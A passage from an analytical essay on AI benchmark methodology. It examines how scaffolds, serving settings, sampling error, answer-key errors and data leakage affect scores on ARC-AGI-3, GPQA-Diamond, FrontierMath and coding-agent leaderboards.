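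| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the small differences within the adapted column probably mean little. The differences between the columns are far too large to be noise. The adapted setup was also cheaper, costing $17,332 at maximum effort compared with $26,098 for the standard setup.

Reasoning effort greatly affected scores on the standard setup but hardly affected them on the adapted one. A plausible reason is that a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again every turn, and does this better when it can think for longer. Oddly, the model scored twice as high on the standard setup with no reasoning as with a little. With reasoning switched off, it may have done its thinking in the visible reply, which the setup kept, while at low effort it did some of that thinking in private, which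 the setup discarded.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each action, the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the setup also began deleting the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit fits at most about 42 grids, and an agent 60 moves into a game could no longer see how the game began.

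GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate scaffold, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same weights thus produced scores of about 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games.

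The last of those is somewhat too high as a measure of ordinary performance. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Someone using an agent for real work usually has no official score for deciding which attempts to repeat. Anyone designing a scaffold can also see the public games, although the team did not change the model's weights.

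### Three meanings of capability

People who disagree about these numbers often mean different things by what a model "can do". They may mean what it does in a fixed, simple setup, the best it does in any setup, or what people can do with the product they use.

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the plain setup and 100% in the best setup. Its score in products would probably be much nearer to 100%, because OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction. But some customers reach the model through other companies' software, which may drop the reasoning as the official setup did, so their result could be closer to 70%. Many products also let the model run code, which ARC Prize's usual setups don't.

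In a separate demonstration, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model execute code. For one maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict how patrols would move. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter. Someone who wants to know what an AI product can do would have no reason to exclude the tools.

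Even a plain setup tests more than the quality of a model's answers. On GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%, Epoch AI recorded an average of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat. The model often failed to write its choice in the required format, and the grader gave no credit for answers it couldn't parse. A person reading the same replies might well have given a higher score.

Defining a model's ability as its best score in any setup has a different problem, because nobody can try every setup. The best result so far is only a lower bound, and it rises as people put more work into scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 has an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.16%, but Strands Agents, which develops an open-source scaffold, reports 99.95% with the same model. (It presumably used the public games, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.) If this definition is right, Opus 5 could have scored that high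 all along, and the official score understated its ability.

Taken literally, though, "any setup" includes a scaffold that already contains the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation released one to make this point. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that humans made. It would do the same with even the weakest model attached. The definition is only useful if it excludes scaffolds that supply information about the particular test.

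Some hints are harder to spot. The official code for TAU-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline customers, included a scaffold that showed the model a few worked examples. After paying for their runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that some of those examples came from the benchmark itself, so they removed the results.

Suppose a model solves 50% of such tasks unaided and 60% with the leaked examples. The 60% is a bad measure of the product, because a real airline's customers won't supply worked answers to their own requests. It is also a bad measure of the model's best performance once the definition excludes answers. But a fixed setup makes conditions equal without guaranteeing that they are sensible, so the 60% might still pass as a plain-setup score, since the scaffold was official and every model could have used it.

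A better way to tell a useful scaffold from a set of hints is to test it on tasks its designers haven't seen. The Provider Adapter does well by that standard. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with it on the semi-private games, and managing long conversations is just as useful in other work.

The evidence on handcrafted scaffolds is more mixed. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds with access to only three public games, then tested them on the full public set. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as clear evidence that performance on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But neither game was among the three the researchers had seen, so the scaffold seems to have transferred very well to one new game and not at all to another, which makes it unreliable but not useless.

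### Standard or tailored setups

One argument against tailored scaffolds is that they can inflate scores. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a team can raise its score by putting enough human instructions into a scaffold, without improving the model at anything else. The score then partly measures the skill of the people who wrote the instructions. SPEC forbids compilers tuned narrowly to its benchmarks for much the same reason.

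Tailoring also makes scores harder to compare. If one company spends six months on its scaffold and another spends a week, a 10-point gap between their scores is weak evidence about which model is better. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing", or repeatedly adjusting it and keeping whatever raises the score on that test. A scaffold chosen this way may do worse on new tasks, just as a kernel chosen because of a lucky result would.

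Scaffold changes also make scores harder to compare over time. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a planning tool for SWE-bench Verified and removed it for Claude 4, so the two scores reflect slightly different scaffolds as well as different models.

OpenAI argues the opposite, that a plain setup can understate what a model does in practice. It trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products provide that reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled company staff because the model had already finished the long game *Pokémon FireRed*. They also say that earlier low scores on another public benchmark turned out to come from a generic setup that dropped reasoning.

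OpenAI's explanation is convincing, even though the company benefits from the higher figure. ARC Prize later got the same kind of improvement on semi-private games, and MiniMax's M2 had also performed worse when its earlier reasoning was lost. The charge of inflation doesn't fit these settings very well either, because they contain no strategies for the games and any API customer can switch them on.

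The objection about comparison is harder to answer. In July, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% with the two settings, beat Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. But Sol's score was for the public games and Opus 5's was for the semi-private set. With the official setup, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the two sets are not interchangeable. Opus 5 was also tested without an adapted setup.

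According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason to keep the setup the same, but it doesn't show that the setup suits every model equally well. A model trained to write useful visible notes loses less when its private reasoning disappears than one trained to rely on that reasoning. The split between Claude and OpenAI models on Online Mind2Web suggests that there may be no neutral scaffold.

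The standard score has some advantages over the adapted one. ARC Prize argues that the standard setup provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with it. The standard setup also leaves room to measure progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%, while the adapted score could only go from 99.9% to 100%. Some of that 7.6-point rise may be chance, and it could reflect better note-taking as much as better puzzle-solving.

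The boundary between model and scaffold also moves. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Outsiders first used it with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas in today's scaffolds will also be built into models. A future "plain" setup may therefore include behaviour that would count as tailoring now.

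According to Epoch AI, a standard scaffold, such as the deliberately simple mini-SWE-agent, is usually enough for comparing models. Finding out what the best systems can do requires leading products such as Claude Code, which take more engineering work and make the results harder to reproduce. Even careful evaluators have to compromise. Epoch AI says it runs OpenAI's models through the older Chat Completions interface, although OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer one.

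Publishing both the standard and the adapted score seems best when there are resources to produce both. ARC Prize adopted this policy in September 2026 and promised to label each condition on its leaderboard. A reader choosing an assistant can then use the adapted score, and a researcher who wants one method for all companies can use the standard score. The gap between the scores shows how much performance a customer could lose by connecting to the model badly.

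However, the labels easily get lost. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and doesn't mention the setup in that sentence. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to OpenAI's use of the figure and points out that ARC Prize published both scores on launch day.

ARC Prize's own summary, *Results*, can mislead because it puts all ARC-AGI-3 scores in one column without naming the setup. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent rise of 92 points in under two months. The July figure comes from the standard setup, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like rise was about 55 points.

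## How setup effects compare with differences between models

Premise 4 is that AI scores depend on tuning in the same way as LINPACK's, and that the effect is larger than the differences between models. "Larger" needs a definition, because neither models nor setups differ by one fixed amount. We can define it by scoring several models in several setups and comparing the variation due to the model with the variation due to the setup.

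### Dividing up the variation

The scores in this table are invented:

| | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 76 | 73 |
| Model B | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| Model C | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Suppose an evaluator tests only A and B. Their four scores average 63.5, and the squared distances from that average add up to 411, the total variation. If every score equalled its model's average, each would be 9.5 points from 63.5, and the squares would add up to 4 × 9.5² = 361. The difference between the models therefore accounts for 361/411, or 88%, of the variation. The same calculation with the setup averages, 60 and 67, gives 49, or 12%. The remaining 1 is the interaction, which arises because the second setup raises B's score slightly more than A's.

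With A and C instead, the total is only 20. None of it comes from the model, because A and C both average 73. The setup accounts for 16 and the interaction for 4. C leads by two points in setup 1, but A leads by two in setup 2. Changing the setup still raises A by six points, but A is now compared with a model whose scores are much closer to its own.

Researchers divide the total differently. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, counts the interaction as part of the scaffold's share and reports variation between repeated runs separately. By that count, the setup's share for A and C would be 100% instead of 80%.

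Two current models resemble A and C. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. ARC Prize also lists 97.7% for Fable and 100% for Astra. Astra's higher score comes from an adapted setup, and Fable's presumably does too. The setup accounts for about 94% of the variation among these four scores, and the model for less than 2%. Fable leads on the standard setup and Astra on the adapted one, though Astra's lead is only 2.3 points and these are single runs.

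### Models and scaffolds on two leaderboards

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, divided the variation on two public leaderboards for coding agents. The method estimates an ability for each run and a difficulty for each task, with

log-odds of solving the task = ability − difficulty.

It then splits ability into a part for the model, a part for the scaffold and a part for the particular pair. The last part covers scaffolds that suit some models better than others, but also luck and unrecorded differences between runs. These are the shares, with 95% intervals where Bulut gives them:

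| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs only | 35 | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |

The 38% in the first row is hard to trust. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear with only one scaffold, so a high score could be due to the model or the scaffold. The second row keeps only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two models. That leaves ten models and ten scaffolds, so the intervals are wide. Terminal-Bench has more overlap between models and scaffolds, so its estimates are more reliable.

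On a Terminal-Bench task that an average agent solves half the time, switching to a model one standard deviation better than average raises the chance of success to about 82%, compared with about 62% for a scaffold one standard deviation better than average.

Bulut also tried to predict the score of a run left out of the data. On Terminal-Bench, predicting the average score of the same model's other runs was off by 4.9 points, and adding information about the scaffold reduced the error to 4.1. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold information didn't help. Most of what could be predicted about an agent's score came from knowing which model it used.

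Which of two models scores higher sometimes depends on the scaffold. Bulut found 15 cases on SWE-bench Verified where two models had both run in the same two scaffolds. The order reversed in two of these cases, and the gaps between the models were small in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

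Teams choose their models and scaffolds together, so these are not controlled experiments. The model's share is large partly because the leaderboards mix old and new models. The SWE-bench runs span almost three years, and their scores range from 0.4% to 79.2%. If Terminal-Bench included only models of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds instead of about 1.5, the model's share would fall from 88% to about 22%, assuming scaffolds and model-scaffold pairs still varied as much as in Bulut's data.

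In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific problems, the scaffold affected scores more than the model did, though the models compared were fairly similar. Switching HY4 from the CodeBuddy scaffold to DSH raised its score by 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4). Excluding runs that timed out reduced this difference to 8.6 points. Replacing HY4 Flash with HY4 in CodeBuddy raised the score by 5.1 points, and HY4 beat a DeepSeek model by 6.0 points in DSH.

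Over a wider range of tests, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) is less conclusive. In its pooled data, task difficulty accounts for about 33% of the variation, differences between benchmarks for 26% and unexplained causes for 24%. The scaffold's share is uncertain because most scaffolds appear in only one benchmark. The paper concludes that rankings of models alone are less reliable than they look.

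Very small tests are of little use for comparing setup effects with differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test on 15 customer-service tasks in which changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, or four tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score by 13 points, or two tasks.

### Gains over time

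Differences between older and newer models are much larger than differences between current rivals:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 93 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6% (o4-mini, July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 91 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 70 |

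Gains like these could partly reflect changes in the setup, so it matters whether the setup stayed the same.

The setup seems to have changed least on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported the 3% score in *ARC-AGI-2*, and ARC Prize lists the 95.8% score. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the model receives a puzzle and returns an answer grid with no scaffold or tools, so a better scaffold can't explain any of the gain. But ARC Prize sets token limits and reasoning effort separately for each model, so newer models may have been allowed to reason for longer.

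The best launch-day score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was 6.25%, or three of the 48 private problems, according to Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, gives the more exact figure of 97.6%, or 40 of 41.

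In between, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, changed both the limits and the problems. It increased the token budget tenfold in November 2025, after models had begun to run out of tokens more often (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In June 2026, it corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

The corrections can explain only part of the gain. Even if o4-mini had correctly solved all 12 corrected problems and the old version had marked every one wrong, the model's score on the revised set would have been at most 15 out of 41, or 37%. That leaves a gain of 61 points. Some of this may come from the larger token budget, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

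*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gives 0.50% as the best ARC-AGI-3 score at launch. By June 2026, the ARC Prize foundation had changed the standard setup slightly, rewording the default prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a repost of its announcement. However, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 7.8% in July, so at least 62 of the 70 points came after that.

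### The sizes side by side

This table sets the effects from earlier sections beside the differences between models. The effects of correctly working kernels come first.

| Source of the difference | What changed | Test | Size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Rounding, in reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | MATH500 | standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Kernels | Rounding, in the same models | AIME'24 (30 questions) | standard deviation of about 5 |
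| Kernels | Rounding under different server loads | GSM8K | range of 0.3 |
| Kernels | A gemm 10% faster, with a deadline | Invented example | 0.24 |
| Number format | 16 bits to 8 | MMLU | up to 0.8 |
| Number format | 16 bits to 4 | AIME 2022–2025 | 8 |
| Resource limits | Memory and processors | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 |
| Serving | Provider of GLM-4.6 | GPQA-Diamond | about 40 |
| Serving | Loss of earlier reasoning, MiniMax M2 | Tau² | 23 |
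| Scaffold | Standard or adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | ARC-AGI-3 | 36 |
| Model | Five best models | ARC-AGI-2 | 2 |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3 | 55 |
| Model | Gains since 2025 or early 2026 | The three benchmarks above | 70 to 93 |

The claim about size in premise 4 is wrong for kernels. On tests with hundreds of questions, correct kernels have changed scores by a point or two, while newer models have gained 70 points or more. Kernel effects are as large as the differences between models only when the models are nearly tied, as the top five are on ARC-AGI-2. Even then, the kernels' rounding adds noise and doesn't consistently favour the company with the best engineers.

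The claim is closer to the truth for scaffolds and serving. Either can easily change a score by more than the gap between two closely matched models, as the scaffold did in *DeltaScience*. But across whole leaderboards, scores depend far more on the model than on the scaffold, and the largest serving effects come from faults that lower scores.

Premise 4, that AI scores depend on tuning in the same way as LINPACK scores, holds for AI speed tests and for accuracy tests where a deadline makes speed count. It is false as a general claim, because in other tests changes in rounding, number formats and scaffolds affect the answers themselves. Still, a gap of a few points between two models often reflects how someone ran the test more than the models themselves.

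### Sampling error on 198 questions

Chance alone can produce gaps of a few points on GPQA-Diamond. If a model has probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.77 and n = 198, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/198) = 0.030, or 3 points. About two-thirds of the time, the test score will be within 3 points of the model's score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error is 3.6 points at a score of 50% and 1.5 points at 95%.

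If two models each score about 77% on separate sets of 198 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 × 3 ≈ 4.2 points. The difference would need to exceed about 8 points to be statistically significant. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 3,500 questions per model.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more reliable, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Suppose that on a 200-question test, model A gets 20 questions right that model B misses, and B gets 12 right that A misses. A leads by eight questions, or 4.0 points. If the models were equally good, chance would typically produce a lead of √32, or about 5.7 questions (2.8 points), either way, so A's lead is still weak evidence that it is better.

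With errors this large, the range of 74% to 80% in Epoch AI's prompt test with gpt-oss was not statistically significant. If four prompts worked equally well and each mean score had a standard error of 2.5 points, the best would still beat the worst by about 5 points on average, purely by chance. The test therefore doesn't show that the prompt matters, but it can't rule out an effect of a few points.

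Repeating a test reduces only part of the error. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, which averages out the randomness in a model's choice of tokens. But all 16 runs use the same 198 questions, so the error from the choice of questions remains.

### Developers' own scores

A developer has an obvious motive to choose a flattering setup. Epoch AI checked for this by comparing published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers:

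| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
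| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. (Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed.)

That conclusion is sound for large overstatements, but the test can miss small ones. Its standard errors mostly reflect luck in the choice of questions, which affects the developer's score and Epoch AI's equally. A developer could overstate every score by 2 points and pass. Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time. Developers' scores may therefore be slightly high, by an amount that good settings or a lucky run could produce.

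Some mismatches are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but says the exact cause is hard to find because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. The comparison of eight developers left this model out because it included only one model per developer.

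### What agreement can't show

When two evaluators get the same score, neither is likely to have made a large mistake of their own, but both scores may share a flaw. Suppose a model can solve 75% of GPQA-Diamond unaided, but 20 of the questions and their answers leaked into its training data. It would have got about 15 of those right anyway, so memorizing the answers adds about five correct answers, or 2.5 points, to every evaluator's result.

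Wrong answer keys can lower scores. In its June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all problems. Before that, two careful evaluators could have agreed closely on a score that was too low.

A better check for leaks is to compare a model's scores on questions its developer has seen with its scores on questions the developer hasn't seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the check rules out only a large advantage.

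ARC Prize has a similar problem because it must send its semi-private puzzles to the companies whose models it tests. It requires them not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It keeps a separate private set for its yearly competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and that the winning programs can run offline. This shows that a score above 90% is possible on puzzles kept from the AI companies, but it doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% is free of leaks, because the winning programs aren't the commercial models.

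### What a score must state for a small gap to count

If one model scores 3% and another 95.8%, most details of the setup hardly matter. For a gap of 2 or 3 points, a reader needs to know:

- the exact version of the model and its reasoning effort
- the scaffold and its version, with its prompts and tools, and whether it keeps the model's earlier reasoning
- the provider, the date and any settings that differ from the developer's recommendations
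- the limits on tokens, time, money and memory, and what happens when an attempt exceeds them
- the version of the benchmark and the number of questions
- the number of runs, whether the score is an average or the best of them, and how the evaluator counted failed requests
- the standard error, and preferably the result on each question

How an evaluation handles failed requests can affect a score more than any kernel can. Epoch AI gave Grok 4 a score of 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025, but network errors and timeouts had affected eight of the 48 problems, and the grader generally marked those wrong. Those eight problems could have added up to 17 percentage points. Epoch AI published this beside the score, so readers could allow for it.

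For agent benchmarks, Anthropic recommends stating two memory figures for each task, the amount guaranteed and the amount at which the system kills the container. It also suggests running tests at several times and on several days. Bulut asks that leaderboards list the model, the scaffold version and the number of attempts in a fixed format. Currently, 34 of the runs on SWE-bench Verified have no model listed. Bulut also had to discard two runs whose detailed results contradicted their reported scores, including one with a reported score of 69.6% whose file marked every task as unsolved. Keeping those two runs would have made the pair effect look more than five times as large.

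With results for each question, readers can compare two models on the questions where they differ and see when a lead depends on a single answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had wrongly rejected a correct answer from GPT-5 Pro on another of the tier's problems, an error as large as the model's original lead.
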